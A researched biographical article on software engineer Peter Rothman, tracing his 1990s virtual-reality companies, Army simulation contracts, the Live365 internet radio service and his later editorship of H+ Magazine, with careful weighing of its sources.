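# Peter Rothman: Technology Career and Editorship of H+ Magazine

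## Who Peter Rothman is, and the background to the career

Peter Rothman is an American software engineer. In the early 1990s, Rothman ran a small company in the mountains near Santa Cruz, California, that made virtual reality (VR) software, which draws a three-dimensional scene that a user views and moves through in real time. About two decades later, after jobs in graphics software, internet radio and fraud prevention, Rothman was editor of H+ Magazine. The nonprofit Humanity+ publishes the magazine, which covers transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of body, mind and lifespan.

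### The career in outline

The fullest account of Rothman's career is a short author biography that gives no dates and lists his jobs in a few lines. Gennady Stolyarov, a transhumanist writer who edits the website The Rational Argumentator, published it with an interview of Rothman in *How Can Virtual Worlds Help to Improve the Physical World?* Firm dates exist mainly for the VR years, because press releases and newsgroup posts are dated. In *Avatar Partners info* (1993), Rothman signed a March press release as senior partner of one VR company. DIVE Labs' *AmberGL VR Development System Release and Demonstration* (1995) lists him as president of another.

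| Date | Venture | Rothman's part | Where the fact comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, perhaps from 1992 | Avatar Partners, Boulder Creek, California (VR software) | Senior partner, then managing partner | Press releases and posts by Rothman |
| 1995 | DIVE Laboratories, Santa Cruz, California (VR software) | President | Press release by DIVE Labs |
| | MetaTools, later MetaCreations (graphics software) | Ran a product development and engineering team | Biography in Stolyarov |
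| | Live365 (internet radio) | Led development | Biography in Stolyarov |
| | A fraud prevention company, without a name in the biography | Chief scientist | Biography in Stolyarov |
| | Research on analyzing and visualizing text | Researcher | Biography in Stolyarov |
| 2015 or later, perhaps also earlier | H+ Magazine | Editor | Biography in Stolyarov |

Some of this is inference. The 1992 date comes from the DIVE Labs release of August 1995, in which Rothman described the firm's new product, AmberGL, as the culmination of three years of work for the military. The middle rows reverse the order of the biography, on the assumption that it lists the most recent job first, as such notes usually do. The date for the magazine comes from the reading list under the interview, which includes Microsoft's official site for HoloLens, a mixed-reality headset. Microsoft announced HoloLens in January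 2015, so Rothman was editor at some point after that, and may have taken the post well before.

According to the biography, Rothman also "founded and operated a startup software company", raised capital for it and negotiated its sale. The biography does not name the company, and the table has no separate row for it. It may well be one of the two VR firms.

### The kinds of source

The biography reads as if Rothman wrote it or supplied the facts, as people usually do for author biographies. It credits him with "deep experience" and "cutting-edge software", and it asks for good articles for H+ Magazine. The jobs it lists are probably real, since an engineer has little to gain from inventing a job at a company whose former staff can read the page. But "led the development" is a judgment about his own share of the work, and a colleague, a company document or a news report would have to confirm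 it. Without that confirmation, the rows for MetaTools, Live365 and the fraud prevention company rely on Rothman's own account.

The press releases and posts of 1993 to 1995 also come from Rothman or the firms, but they describe work in progress rather than recalling it twenty years later. They appeared on a Usenet newsgroup, one of the public discussion boards that people used before the web became common. The moderators let companies advertise there, but added a note to the DIVE Labs release saying that they did not endorse such postings. The releases are good evidence of where a firm worked, what it offered for sale and what title Rothman used, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. Rothman (1993), in *Information Systems and VR*, called vrTrader, the firm's stock market viewer, the first business application of VR that a customer could buy "off the shelf". That claim needs independent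 confirmation because the firm was selling the product.

In June 1993 a newsgroup reader at the University of Leeds asked about a VR program for share prices, seen "a while ago", that showed colored rectangles floating above a plane. Rothman (1993), in *VR shares application...?*, replied that it was probably the work of "my company Avatar Partners". He was guessing from a vague description, but the question suggests that people outside the firm had seen its software or something very like it.

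Another partial check comes from the trade press. In August 1993, *AI Expert*, a magazine for programmers, published "Virtual Reality for Decision Support Systems", an article by Tom Coull and Rothman. An editor thought it worth four pages, but it was still written by people in the business. The same is true of Rothman's articles in H+ Magazine, which are excellent evidence of what Rothman argued in print but a poor guide to how the magazine fared.

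US government award records are the most independent source for Rothman's early career. The Department of Defense's *FY 1993 SBIR Solicitation Phase I Award Abstracts* (1994) lists a contract with Avatar Partners of Boulder Creek and names Rothman as principal investigator, the person in charge of the research. Congress set up the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program in 1982. It requires every federal agency with an outside research budget of more than $100 million a year to reserve a share for small firms, which was 1.5 percent in 1993.

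An agency publishes a list of topics, and firms send in proposals. Phase I is a feasibility study, typically of up to one person-year of effort over six months. A firm that does well may win a Phase II award, typically for two to five person-years over 24 months. Most of the research and development happens in this phase. In Phase III the firm has to bring the result to market with private money, although the Defense Department may also buy it with other funds.

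The awards were competitive. The department received 11,278 proposals in its 1993 rounds and made 1,285 Phase I awards during the year. These figures do not give an exact success rate, because about a quarter of the awards went to proposals from earlier rounds. Rothman's was one of those awards. Its topic number belongs to the 1992 round, from which the Army made 246 awards in 1993. This is why one database dates the contract to 1992, although it began in May 1993.

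An award of this kind shows that the firm existed, that the Army judged its idea worth a study, and that Rothman was to lead the work, but not that the system worked. The abstract in the government volume is Avatar Partners' own summary of its proposal, so it describes what the firm planned to build.

### Two companies called Avatar Partners, and other Rothmans

More than one company has taken its name from the avatar, the figure that represents a user in a shared virtual world. Inknowvation's *Avatar Partners*, a profile in a private database of SBIR awards, describes a firm in Irvine, California, that builds training systems and maintenance aids for military aircraft. The profile attributes four awards to this firm: two from the Army, dated 1992 and 1995, and two from the Air Force and the Navy, both dated 2022.

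The 1992 award is Rothman's. Inknowvation's separate entry for it, *Object-oriented Virtual Reality System for Weapons System Concept Evaluation*, has the same title, contract number and principal investigator as the Defense Department's volume, but gives the address as Irvine instead of Boulder Creek. Both entries still list the older firm's county, Santa Cruz, where Boulder Creek is located. Irvine is in Orange County, several hundred miles south.

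The rest of the profile also points to two separate companies. The page, last edited in October 2023, describes the Irvine firm as at work "for the past 15 years", which would put its start at around 2008. It does not list Rothman among the managers. The later firm's products are different too. Navy STP, the Navy's program for moving SBIR projects into service, describes an augmented reality tool that AVATAR Partners intends to use to check the wiring of naval aircraft. A common owner or a sale of the name is possible, but neither entry mentions one. Most likely, the database matched the firms by name and overwrote the old address.

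The 1995 award, for infantry simulation, is almost certainly Rothman's too. Stolyarov's biography mentions a concept for training Army infantry in VR, and DIVE Labs advertised infantry training systems in 1995. The mix-up affects the funding total, since the four awards on the profile come to about $3.6 million and the two from the 1990s to about $769,000.

A search for "Rothman", "editor" and "technology" can turn up other people with the same or a similar surname. The easiest to confuse with Peter Rothman is Alan Rothman, who wrote about VR for the *New York Law Journal* in 1991. An extract in Elon University's collection of old predictions describes investment firms that hoped to show portfolios of securities as three-dimensional objects. Two years later, Peter Rothman was selling software for nearly the same purpose. Tony Rothman, a physicist and novelist with an author page at Project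 Syndicate, has written skeptically about new technology. David Rotman, whose surname is one letter shorter, is an editor at *MIT Technology Review*.

### Transhumanism, Humanity+ and the arguments about AI

Transhumanists hold that human nature is not a fixed limit. Reason's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity* calls this idea "radical, self-directed human evolution". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) treats it as a late form of a very old wish to find a way around every limit on human life and happiness. The first issue of H+ Magazine (2008) had articles on specific transhumanist interests, including ending aging, an artificial hippocampus (a part of the brain that forms memories), a headset that reads brain signals, and open-source robots.

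Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. It later took the name Humanity+, often shortened to H+. The organization campaigns for the ethical use of technology to improve the human condition, and an early concern was that only the rich would get the improvements. Its members have never agreed on politics, and in 2004 libertarians and left-leaning liberals fought over its direction.

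They also disagree about AI. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people change technology in ways people cannot predict. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the word to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Here the function is the rate of progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known advocate, expects AI to do everything a person can by 2029 and people to merge with it by 2045.

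Kurzweil is also a prominent transhumanist, and journalists often treat the two ideas as one. The World of Weird Things blog post *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011) objects that a person can want longer life and better memory without expecting machines to take over. So Rothman's editorship of H+ Magazine is not, by itself, evidence of what he believed about AI.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Definitions vary somewhat. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2017) defines an existential threat as anything that could cause extinction or the "irreversible decline of civilization". Torres later discussed the idea with R. U. Sirius, the first editor of H+ Magazine, and argued that it had shifted attention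 from the people who would die to the future humanity would lose. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius called that way of thinking a "bizarre iteration of transhumanism" and recalled encountering little of it as editor between 2007 and 2010.

### A VR system of about 1992

Rothman's press release of March 1993 lists the parts of a complete VR system. An ordinary personal computer with an Intel 80486 processor ran a program that Rothman's firm had written with WorldToolKit, a software toolkit from Sense8. Toolkits like this supply the routines every VR program needs, such as those for loading objects, reading input devices and moving the viewpoint, so the programmer can concentrate on the scene.

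The user wore a helmet with a display in front of the eyes. A tracker made by Polhemus measured the head's position and direction and sent them to the computer. The program worked out what the user should see from there, and two add-in graphics boards drew the picture, presumably one for each eye. This cycle had to repeat many times a second, because a picture that lags behind the head looks wrong and can make the user sick. A sound board made noises seem to come from particular places in the scene. The user moved through the scene by pushing and twisting a Spaceball, a ball on a fixed base that senses force in every direction.

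The technology was severely limited. Objects were simple shapes made of flat polygons, and texture mapping, which pastes an image onto a polygon, was new enough that Rothman listed it first among the firm's improvements. One of the firm's later products could show at most 300 stocks at once. Most people could not afford the equipment. Avatar Partners' *vrTrader* (1993) lists a single graphics board at $1,795, and the most expensive head-mounted displays of the decade cost $40,000 or more. A researcher at Loughborough University in England, who recalls the period in *Virtual Reality 1993*, saw no chance of a grant and made do with a Nintendo glove, Sega 3D glasses and free software.

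The cheap equipment available barely counted as VR. heise online's *VR glasses from the 90s and 2000s* describes the StuntMaster, a headset for game consoles that went on sale in 1993 for about $219. It had one screen of roughly 160 by 120 pixels, so both eyes saw the same flat picture. A rod at the side of the headset registered head turns and sent them to the console as left and right commands, as a joystick would.

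Even in expensive systems, the cables from the helmet and tracker to the computer limited the user's movement, and the helmet hid the real room. An analyst could still use such a system to look at share prices from a chair, but it didn't suit a soldier who had to run, crouch and aim a rifle. This is presumably why Rothman's biography describes the Army project as "unencumbered" infantry training.

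## Virtual reality companies: Avatar Partners and DIVE Laboratories

### Avatar Software and the name

Before Avatar Partners, Rothman apparently had a company called Avatar Software. The evidence is a 1997 essay, *Avatars on the World Wide Web*, by the media artist Victoria Vesna, who interviewed Rothman on December 31, 1996. Vesna calls him the founder of Avatar Software, Avatar Partners and later DIVE Labs. By her account, Rothman and a partner found the word "avatar" in a dictionary in 1982 and liked Webster's definition, the embodiment of a concept or philosophy in a person. Vesna does not name the partner, say when Avatar Software was founded or describe its products.

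By the time of the interview, people were arguing over who had first used "avatar" for a figure on a computer screen. The novelist Neal Stephenson claimed it for *Snow Crash* (1992), but most people credited Randy Farmer and Chip Morningstar, who had built the online world Habitat in the 1980s. Rothman told Vesna that anyone who claimed to know "would be inventing the facts". The 1982 date would put Rothman ahead of both, but he was recalling it fourteen years later, and he had used the word to name a company, not a user's figure.

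According to Vesna, a firm called Avatar Financial Associates threatened to sue Avatar Partners over the name, claiming to have registered it first.

Rothman may have worked in defense research before VR. A Peter L. Rothman was first author of *Fusion or confusion* (Rothman and Denton, 1991), a survey of data fusion, in which a computer combines the readings of several sensors into one picture, for example of an approaching aircraft. The paper appeared in a conference volume on target classification. The press releases from Boulder Creek never use a middle initial, so this could be someone else. Avatar Partners' first known program is slight evidence that he is the same person, because it used algorithms from missile and fighter control, which few small software firms would have had.

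### The Metaphor Mixer

That program was an improved version of the Metaphor Mixer, which Maxus Systems International, a software company and fund manager in New York, had built to follow many stock markets at once. According to The Independent's *Virtual reality takes fund managers into cyberspace*, the Metaphor Mixer divided the screen like a chessboard, with countries down the side and industries along the top. In the square for London pharmaceuticals, for example, each company was a poker chip bearing its logo. The chip's shape showed the company's market value. Its height above the board showed the day's percentage change in price, and its color changed with its height. A chip could also blink or spin if the stock met a condition the user had set.

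George Gabriel, who ran foreign equity trading at ABD Securities in New York, used the program to help plan hedges, trades that offset the risk of other trades. He told the newspaper that it showed right away which markets had moved a lot overnight, and that it would help most with half a dozen markets or more.

Maxus had built the program with Sense8's WorldToolKit. Sense8 hired Avatar Partners to produce an enhanced version, probably to show what the toolkit could do. In the March 1993 release, Rothman listed the additions: texture mapping to paint company logos on the shapes, three-dimensional sound, voice commands, navigation aids and an "intelligent agent" that guided the user.

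It is hard to tell how much of this was new. The Independent described Maxus's own program as also having logos on the chips and an automatic pilot, drawn as a spinning asteroid, that could search for stocks and fly around the board with the user. Maxus may already have had simpler versions of these features, or it may have taken over the ones Avatar Partners wrote. Either way, the basic design of a grid with shapes floating above it came from Maxus.

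According to Rothman (1993), the enhanced version was soon shown at a demonstration of Intel's new Pentium processor. *Metaphor Mixer* quotes a *San Jose Mercury News* report that an Intel executive ran a VR stock analysis program with floating corporate symbols and a talking agent that responded to spoken commands. The quoted passage does not name the program, but the description fits the features Rothman had listed two weeks earlier.

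### A trader's view in vrTrader

In August 1993 Avatar Partners announced its own product, vrTrader. It ran on a 486 or Pentium PC and took its prices from a Signal box, which received market data over FM radio or cable television. Users could choose from more than 55,000 stocks, options, futures and market indices, and display up to 300 at once.

A trader first chose what to watch and set limits, such as a price or a trading volume. The program placed each stock on a grid, with industries along one axis and stock exchanges along the other, so that a bank's shares always appeared in the same area. When a stock passed one of the limits, its object changed color, spun, blinked or set off a sound. The idea was that people notice one spinning object among 300 still ones much faster than they can read 300 lines of prices. Ben Delaney, who published a VR industry journal, made this case to The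 Independent, saying that the brain is "wired to look for visual exceptions".

A spinning object does not show the actual price, so the trader used a head-up display, a layer of text and symbols over the scene like the one in a fighter pilot's view. The trader selected a stock by looking at it or speaking a command. The display then showed its price and volume, and a voice gave its name. To reach a stock on the far side of the grid, the trader could fly along an arrow pointing to it or follow the agent, which took spoken commands and answered with recorded speech.

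The agent steered with algorithms "originally developed for the control of missiles and fighter aircraft". This is less strange than it sounds. A missile's computer has a moving body, a target and a limit on how sharply the body can turn, and so does a program that flies a viewpoint smoothly through a scene. A common rule for missiles is proportional navigation:

a = N × V × ω

Here *a* is the sideways acceleration, *V* is the speed at which the missile closes on the target, *ω* is the rate at which the direction to the target rotates, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction to the target stops changing while the distance shrinks, the missile is on course to hit, and under this rule it does not turn further. Avatar Partners did not say whether the agent used this rule.

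Guidance algorithms could only get the user to a stock, not determine whether it was worth buying. The firm said the agent could lead traders to "buying opportunities" but did not explain how it found them. The agent may simply have gone to stocks that had passed the trader's own limits.

The software cost $1,995, or $3,790 with the graphics board. The Signal box cost another $295 for FM or $495 for cable, and real-time prices started at about $250 a month. With the graphics board and FM box, a trader would have spent about $7,100 in the first year, not counting the computer. Stereo viewing, sound and voice control were options with no listed price. The firm described to the press a version in which stereo glasses made the stocks appear to float in front of the monitor. A trader who paid only the base price saw the scene on an ordinary flat screen and probably steered without voice commands.

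Data Broadcasting Corporation, which sold the Signal box, later agreed to market vrTrader. It stood to benefit because every customer needed its receiver and a subscription. In a short news item, Tech Monitor reported that the program showed each share as a colored pole that could grow, spin, blink or make a sound. It reported that users could choose from over 9,500 shares on three US exchanges, far below the firm's figure of 55,000. The larger figure includes options and futures, which probably explains most of the gap. Users could view shares but not buy them through the program. A $700 Windows add-on was due in February, presumably of 1994.

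### Was vrTrader the first of its kind?

In his newsgroup post, Rothman called vrTrader the first "off the shelf" business application of VR and said it was on display at the Zurich stock exchange. The claim depends on the words "off the shelf", because vrTrader was not the first business application of VR, or even the first for stocks. By Rothman's own account, a trade journal had nominated the original Metaphor Mixer as the best VR application of 1992. The reading list *financial visualizations and VR* includes a *Forbes* article on three-dimensional investment software from June 1992 and work at Columbia University on virtual worlds for complex data.

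Maxus licensed the Metaphor Mixer to trading houses. WatersTechnology's *Virtual Reality System For Data Presentation Used By Traders, Managers* reported that ABD Securities and TIAA/CREF, a large pension fund, had VR tools from Maxus. vrTrader, by contrast, had a published price and ran on a computer that a single trader could buy. It may well have been the first VR business program sold that way, but the only source for this is the seller.

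Rothman's post replied to Toni Emerson of the University of Washington, who had passed on the reference to Coull and Rothman's *AI Expert* article on decision support systems. Such programs organize data to help a person make a choice, which is a fair description of vrTrader. Emerson said that, "according to my grapevine", Sense8 and Avatar Partners had an interesting demonstration of financial data, so word of the work had spread beyond the two firms by the summer of 1993.

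There is much less evidence that people bought it. Neither the firm nor Tech Monitor gave sales figures. *Will Virtual Reality Replace Charts For Visual Data Management?*, an article in the trade publication WatersTechnology, reported that some traders and money managers had VR on their desks but described its use by retail brokers as "light years away".

### Virtual crew stations for the Army

While working on vrTrader, the firm also carried out the Phase I study that Rothman led for the Army. Inknowvation lists an award of $50,260 and an end date of February 14, 1994, nine months after the work began.

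The Army wanted to try out new vehicles in simulated battles before building them. Simulators at the time needed a physical mock-up of each crew station, the place where a driver or gunner sits, including its controls and displays. These mock-ups were slow and expensive to make, and moving a display meant rebuilding part of the mock-up. Avatar Partners proposed to put the crew station in VR instead, so that a designer could change it in software.

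The firm planned to build a quick prototype with its own desktop VR system and a software design it called ObjectVision. In this object-oriented design, the program consisted of self-contained objects, each with its own data and behavior, and a new object could inherit most of its features from an existing one. To test a new gauge, a designer could copy an old one and change only what was different.

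The idea was sound, but the equipment of the day limited it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, reviewed the field in *Virtual Reality and Technologies for Combat Simulation* (1994). It noted that one headset and glove could in principle simulate a fighter cockpit, a ship's bridge and a tank turret in successive sessions. They did not yet match the realism of the best cockpit mock-ups in any of these uses. A gunner in a headset also has no real handle to grip, which matters when the purpose is to test whether a person can work the controls.

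Inknowvation lists no Phase II for this project, so the Army probably did not take it beyond the study. The firm had more success with its work on foot soldiers.

### DIVE and the missing infantry

By the early 1990s, the Army could link vehicle simulators in different places into one battle. The protocol for this was Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS), a set of standard messages. Each simulator regularly tells the others what its vehicle is, where it is and how fast it is moving. To save messages, the receiving computers work out the vehicle's position between updates. In the simplest case they assume a constant velocity:

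p(t) = p₀ + v₀ × (t − t₀)

Here *p₀* and *v₀* are the position and velocity in the last message, which the vehicle's computer sent at time *t₀*. The sending computer makes the same calculation and sends a correction only when the true position is too far from the estimate. A tank that drives straight ahead therefore needs few messages. When one vehicle fires at another, the shooter's computer sends a message about the shot, and the target's computer calculates the damage and reports the result.

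The system was poorly suited to simulating soldiers on foot. According to the abstract in Inknowvation's *Next Generation Dismounted Infantry Interactive Simulation* (1994), participants sat inside vehicle mock-ups, an approach that could not extend to infantry. A foot soldier has no vehicle controls, so the simulator has to track the soldier's body. The body is also harder to describe in a message than a tank, because other players need to see whether a soldier is kneeling, crawling or aiming.

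In Avatar Partners' Dismounted Infantry Virtual Environment (DIVE), a soldier would wear a headset while cameras tracked the body's movements, so no cables would tie the soldier to a computer. Inknowvation's *Avatar Partners Profile* lists a Phase II award of $718,728 for the project under 1995.

Inknowvation's records for this award do not list an investigator, but Rothman announced the contract as president of Avatar Partners in a February 1995 press release, *Army to develop "holodeck-like" virtual reality system* (Rothman, 1995). He called DIVE "the first step towards the creation of the holodeck", the room in *Star Trek* that can simulate any place. It is unclear from the release whether he also led the research, as he had on the crew stations.

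Rothman put the contract at $1 million, but the award record lists about $720,000, which is the safer figure. He may have rounded up, or counted an earlier phase or options that the Army had not yet taken up.

In the planned system, each soldier would stand in a "DIVE Chamber" run by more than a dozen computers, and up to twenty chambers would share one battlefield. The soldier would see a virtual body that copied his movements as he walked, climbed or handled objects. The plan also included a wireless headset, a wearable computer, voice recognition, surround sound, computer-controlled characters and dummy weapons with sensors. Twenty chambers would have needed more than 240 computers, which the contract could hardly have paid for, so twenty was probably a design limit rather than the number the firm meant to build. The firm promised to publish the system's interfaces in late 1995 so that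 other companies could connect their equipment to it.

At least one part of DIVE seems to have existed before the Phase II award. In the summer of 1994, Blanchard reported in the *AI Magazine* column *Applied AI News* that Avatar Partners and General Reality, a San Jose company, had developed a DIVE belt, a wireless interface that let the wearer move without getting tangled in cords. The column consists of short items of company news, so Blanchard may have relied on what the firms told him. He also reported that the Army was already paying for the project. That money may have come from a Phase I award for the infantry work.

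No test results for the full system are known. In November 1995 the Army command that had funded DIVE began the Dismounted Warrior Network, another project on simulation for foot soldiers, which Jones describes in *Dismounted Warrior Network Experiments*. The timing makes a connection with DIVE possible, but there is no direct evidence of one. The biography that Stolyarov published two decades later describes the infantry work only as "a concept", which suggests that the Army never put the system into regular use.

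### DIVE Laboratories and AmberGL

By August 1995 Rothman was president of DIVE Laboratories, a Santa Cruz company evidently named after the Army project. It is unclear whether this was Avatar Partners under a new name or a separate company. DIVE Laboratories sold AmberGL, a programmers' toolkit for building virtual worlds, which competed with Sense8's WorldToolKit. The name appears to come from AmberC++, an extension to WorldToolKit that Avatar Partners had used to write vrTrader.

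AmberGL drew its scenes with OpenGL, a standard set of graphics commands, and ran on Windows NT and on Silicon Graphics workstations. It supported graphics accelerators, sound from particular directions and headsets with head tracking. It could also read VRML, a file format for three-dimensional scenes on the web. DIVE Labs planned versions for DOS and for the Windows systems most people had at home.

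The most unusual feature was that several people could meet in one virtual world over the internet. DIVE Labs connected them using the Virtual Environment Transfer Protocol (VETP), which it had derived from DIS and said it also used in its infantry training systems. Infantry training and online meetings both require each computer to track where the other participants are and what they are doing. But DIS simulators usually send their messages directly to one another, while AmberGL connected its users through a central server. A server can send each user only the messages they need, which was a real advantage over the slow connections of 1995. DIVE Labs gave few details of VETP, so it is hard to tell how much of DIS remained in it.

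The company planned to release a free test version on its website on September 1, 1995, and to sell a commercial version for $149. It also announced a demonstration for September 30 at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, where it would build a VRML browser on stage. The low price was part of Rothman's plan to have the firm's military work "brought down to a consumer level".

Users disagreed about the result. In an October 1996 newsgroup discussion, one complained that Amber had a lot of potential "but really fell short", doubted that DIVE Labs had ever sold a usable version, and said the commercial product they had paid for should still have been a beta. Another had found a tutorial and several demo programs but had to "hack at it quite a bit".

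Bernatchez (1996), who was building a VR system at Université Laval in Quebec, defended the toolkit. He found the documentation poor but the support "superb", with answers to most of his emails within a day, and thought the toolkit already compared well with much more expensive ones such as WorldToolKit. These are the views of three people, but they show that the commercial version reached customers and still had flaws a year after the announcement. DIVE Labs had told Bernatchez to expect version 1.4, with many improvements, within a few weeks. By the end of the year, the graphics software company MetaTools had bought DIVE, and Rothman was working there.

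## MetaTools, the internet radio service Live365 and fraud prevention

### The sale of DIVE Laboratories

According to the biography in Stolyarov, Rothman negotiated the sale of a startup. It was almost certainly DIVE Laboratories, though this is an inference from the fact that MetaTools bought DIVE and Rothman went on to run an engineering team there. Rothman's newsgroup post *DIVE Labs relocates* (1995) gives the firm's name as DIVE Laboratories, Inc., "formerly Avatar Partners, Inc.", so DIVE was the company he had started, under a new name.

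MetaTools' securities filings are the obvious place to look for the terms of the sale. In April 1997, MetaTools and Fractal Design, another maker of graphics software, sent their shareholders a joint document about a planned merger. Fractal Design's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (1997) lists Real Time Geometry, bought in December 1996, and Specular International, bought in April 1997, in its discussion of MetaTools' acquisitions, but not DIVE. This is weak evidence against the sale, since companies usually single out only the purchases that matter to investors, and a small firm with a $149 toolkit would hardly have mattered to investors in a company with 1996 revenue of $28.0 million.

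The accounts are still consistent with a small purchase. MetaTools recorded about $15.2 million in acquisition costs for 1996. One table in the filing shows the year without the costs of the Real Time Geometry deal, and $733,000 in acquisition costs remains. Some of that could be the cost of buying DIVE, but it could also be spending on Real Time Geometry that the accountants treated differently.

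The sale probably took place in 1996. DIVE Labs (1995) was still issuing press releases as an independent company in August 1995, and MetaTools had little money for acquisitions until it sold shares to the public that December. Its cash rose from $3.3 million at the end of 1994 to $46.9 million a year later.

The price MetaTools paid for DIVE is unknown. MetaTools bought Real Time Geometry and Specular largely with its own shares. If it did the same for DIVE, the value of the deal depended heavily on when the sellers sold their shares. MetaTools shares reached $41 in the second quarter of 1996 and closed at $7.25 on April 21, 1997.

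### MetaTools and MetaCreations

MetaTools, based in Carpinteria, California, sold software to designers, artists and home users. Much of it consisted of plug-ins, which add functions to other programs such as Adobe Photoshop. Three products brought in most of the company's revenue in 1996: Kai's Power Tools, which provides image effects; Kai's Power Goo, which distorts photos; and Bryce, which generates three-dimensional landscapes.

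MetaTools was spending heavily on 3D graphics when Rothman worked there. It had 22 people in Princeton, New Jersey, developing Real Time Geometry's technology, and it bought Specular partly to get that technology into use faster. DIVE already had a toolkit that drew 3D scenes in real time, which is probably why the company wanted it.

After the merger with Fractal, planned for the end of May 1997, MetaTools became MetaCreations. The biography gives both names, so Rothman probably stayed through the change. It calls the employer a "global multi-million dollar public software company". Fractal Design supports this description, reporting that MetaTools traded on Nasdaq and made about 36 percent of its 1996 sales abroad. Rothman is not among the five executives whose pay appears in the filing, which is unsurprising for someone who ran a single engineering team. The biography does not name any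 product the team made.

### From 3D home pages to radio

Rothman's next known job was chief technology officer of Nanocosm, a startup that Alex Sanford and Steve Follmer founded. Its product was NanoHome, a website of 3D virtual homes, and Rothman's background suited it well.

The idea for a radio service came from an employee, Andy Volk, who had worked out a plan for community radio using SHOUTcast, a program that lets people broadcast music over the internet from their own computers. He and Rothman developed it as a side project, and it opened to the public as Live365 in July 1999. Demand was strong enough that Nanocosm soon dropped virtual homes and switched to radio. The name came from the free offer, which allowed each station up to 365 listeners at once and 365 megabytes of storage.

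Work on the project probably began in 1998. In *Radio revolution*, a June 2001 profile of Sanford for Princeton alumni, MacKay (2001) called the site three years old but said the company had been in business for about two. Both figures make sense if the first is counted from the start of the project and the second from the launch.

Rothman's biography says he "led the development" of Live365. That is fair as a description of the engineering, though the idea was Volk's and the company belonged to its founders. *Live365*, a profile in the trade magazine Streaming Media from the first half of 2001, offers some outside support. It refers to the engineers as "Rothman's team" and quotes him on nearly every technical decision. The details came largely from Rothman, but the magazine clearly regarded him as in charge of the technology.

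### How an MP3 file became a broadcast

A Live365 broadcaster started with a collection of MP3 files. The MP3 format makes recordings smaller by discarding sounds that listeners are unlikely to notice. Live365 could have used Microsoft's or RealNetworks' format instead, and Rothman told Streaming Media that there might have been economic reasons to do so. But users did not have files in those formats, so the company would have had to persuade them to convert their music before they could broadcast.

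Users then had to upload the files to Live365's computers. At first they did this by File Transfer Protocol (FTP), which required a separate program and some technical knowledge. In November 1999 the company introduced "easycast", which let people upload files through a web page. Rothman said it had "fueled the growth of Live365", at least in the number of broadcasters. At 64 kilobits per second, a modest quality for music, the free 365 megabytes held nearly 13 hours of sound.

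The broadcaster then chose whether the songs would play in a set order or at random. In *Radio Clambake*, Sands interviewed a station owner who ran a jazz station and a mixed one this way. Live365 paid the music royalties, and in return broadcasters had to follow rules, such as limiting how many songs by one artist they played in an hour and not announcing the whole playlist in advance. Rules like these keep listeners from using a radio station to hear any song on request, which requires a different and usually more expensive license.

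Live365's own server program, Nanocaster, then read the stored files one after another and sent them to each listener as a continuous stream, so the broadcaster could switch off their computer. Live365 called this Basic mode. In Live mode, the broadcaster sent in a live program and Nanocaster passed it on. In Relay mode, Nanocaster rebroadcast a stream that already existed elsewhere on the internet.

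In 1999, someone who streamed directly from a home computer had to send a separate copy to every listener, and a home connection could handle only a few. With Live365, the broadcaster sent the music once and the company made the copies for listeners.

### Why the team wrote its own server

Rothman presented Live365's decision to build its own streaming software as a last resort. "We didn't want to develop our own server," he told Streaming Media, and he said the team hadn't wanted to develop the player or the broadcasting tools either. The team had looked at SHOUTcast, the program behind Volk's original idea, and at Icecast, a free, open-source alternative. Rothman concluded that either would have needed many more machines to serve the same audience, and that the company could not have afforded them. By 2001 Nanocaster was on its third version.

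Part of the saving may have come from leaving stations idle when they had no listeners. A writer for WFMU, an independent radio station in New Jersey, found more than 10,000 streams on Live365 and noted that broadcasters typically outnumbered listeners by more than five to one, so most streams had no listeners. With SHOUTcast, a broadcaster's computer normally feeds the server all the time, even if nobody is listening. A server that already has the files can wait until someone tunes in. It is not certain that Nanocaster worked this way, but Live365 had a strong reason to want this because thousands of its stations were empty.

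Nanocaster ran on Sun servers with two processors each. Rothman considered how many streams each machine could handle and, because Live365 rented space in a data center, how many machines would fit in a square foot and how much power they drew.

### The bandwidth bill

An internet radio company also has to pay for its connection, and this cost grows with the audience. A conventional station's transmitter costs the same to run for ten listeners as for ten thousand, but an internet station sends each listener a separate stream. The capacity it needs is

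B = r × n

where *r* is the bit rate of one stream and *n* is the number of people listening at the same time. If Live365 had 10,000 stations and one listener for every five of them, it had 2,000 listeners. At 64 kilobits per second each, they needed 128 megabits per second, about an eighth of what a gigabit line can carry.

Live365 could afford the free offer only because most stations had few listeners. If all 10,000 stations had reached their limit of 365 listeners, Live365 would have had 3.65 million listeners and needed about 234 gigabits per second of bandwidth, more than 1,800 times as much.

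This is why Rothman's team was interested in mp3PRO, a version of MP3 due in summer 2001. It stores the lower frequencies as ordinary MP3 and adds a little data that the player uses to reconstruct the higher ones. In Radio World's *The COO of Live365 Lists Six Reasons to Consider Streaming Now*, Live365's chief operating officer said that mp3PRO at 32 kilobits per second sounded like MP3 at 64. In the example, using the lower bitrate would cut the load from 128 to 64 megabits per second.

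According to the same article, Windows Media is on a par with mp3PRO. If that was already true when Live365 chose MP3, the choice roughly doubled the bandwidth needed for a given sound quality. Rothman had evidently accepted higher bandwidth costs to get more broadcasters, and mp3PRO offered a way to lower those costs without giving up the MP3 format.

### One building in San Jose

Live365 began with equipment at two sites in Silicon Valley and one on the East Coast. By 2001 it had moved everything to a single site in San Jose, which Rothman said was much cheaper to run and easier to maintain.

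Unlike Live365, much of the industry was moving toward "edge delivery", which keeps copies of files at many places around the network so that each listener can get them from somewhere nearby. According to Streaming Media, Live365 would have had to copy four terabytes of data to each location. Rothman said he asked every edge delivery company to prove that its service would pay for itself, though even doubling revenue might not have been enough for him.

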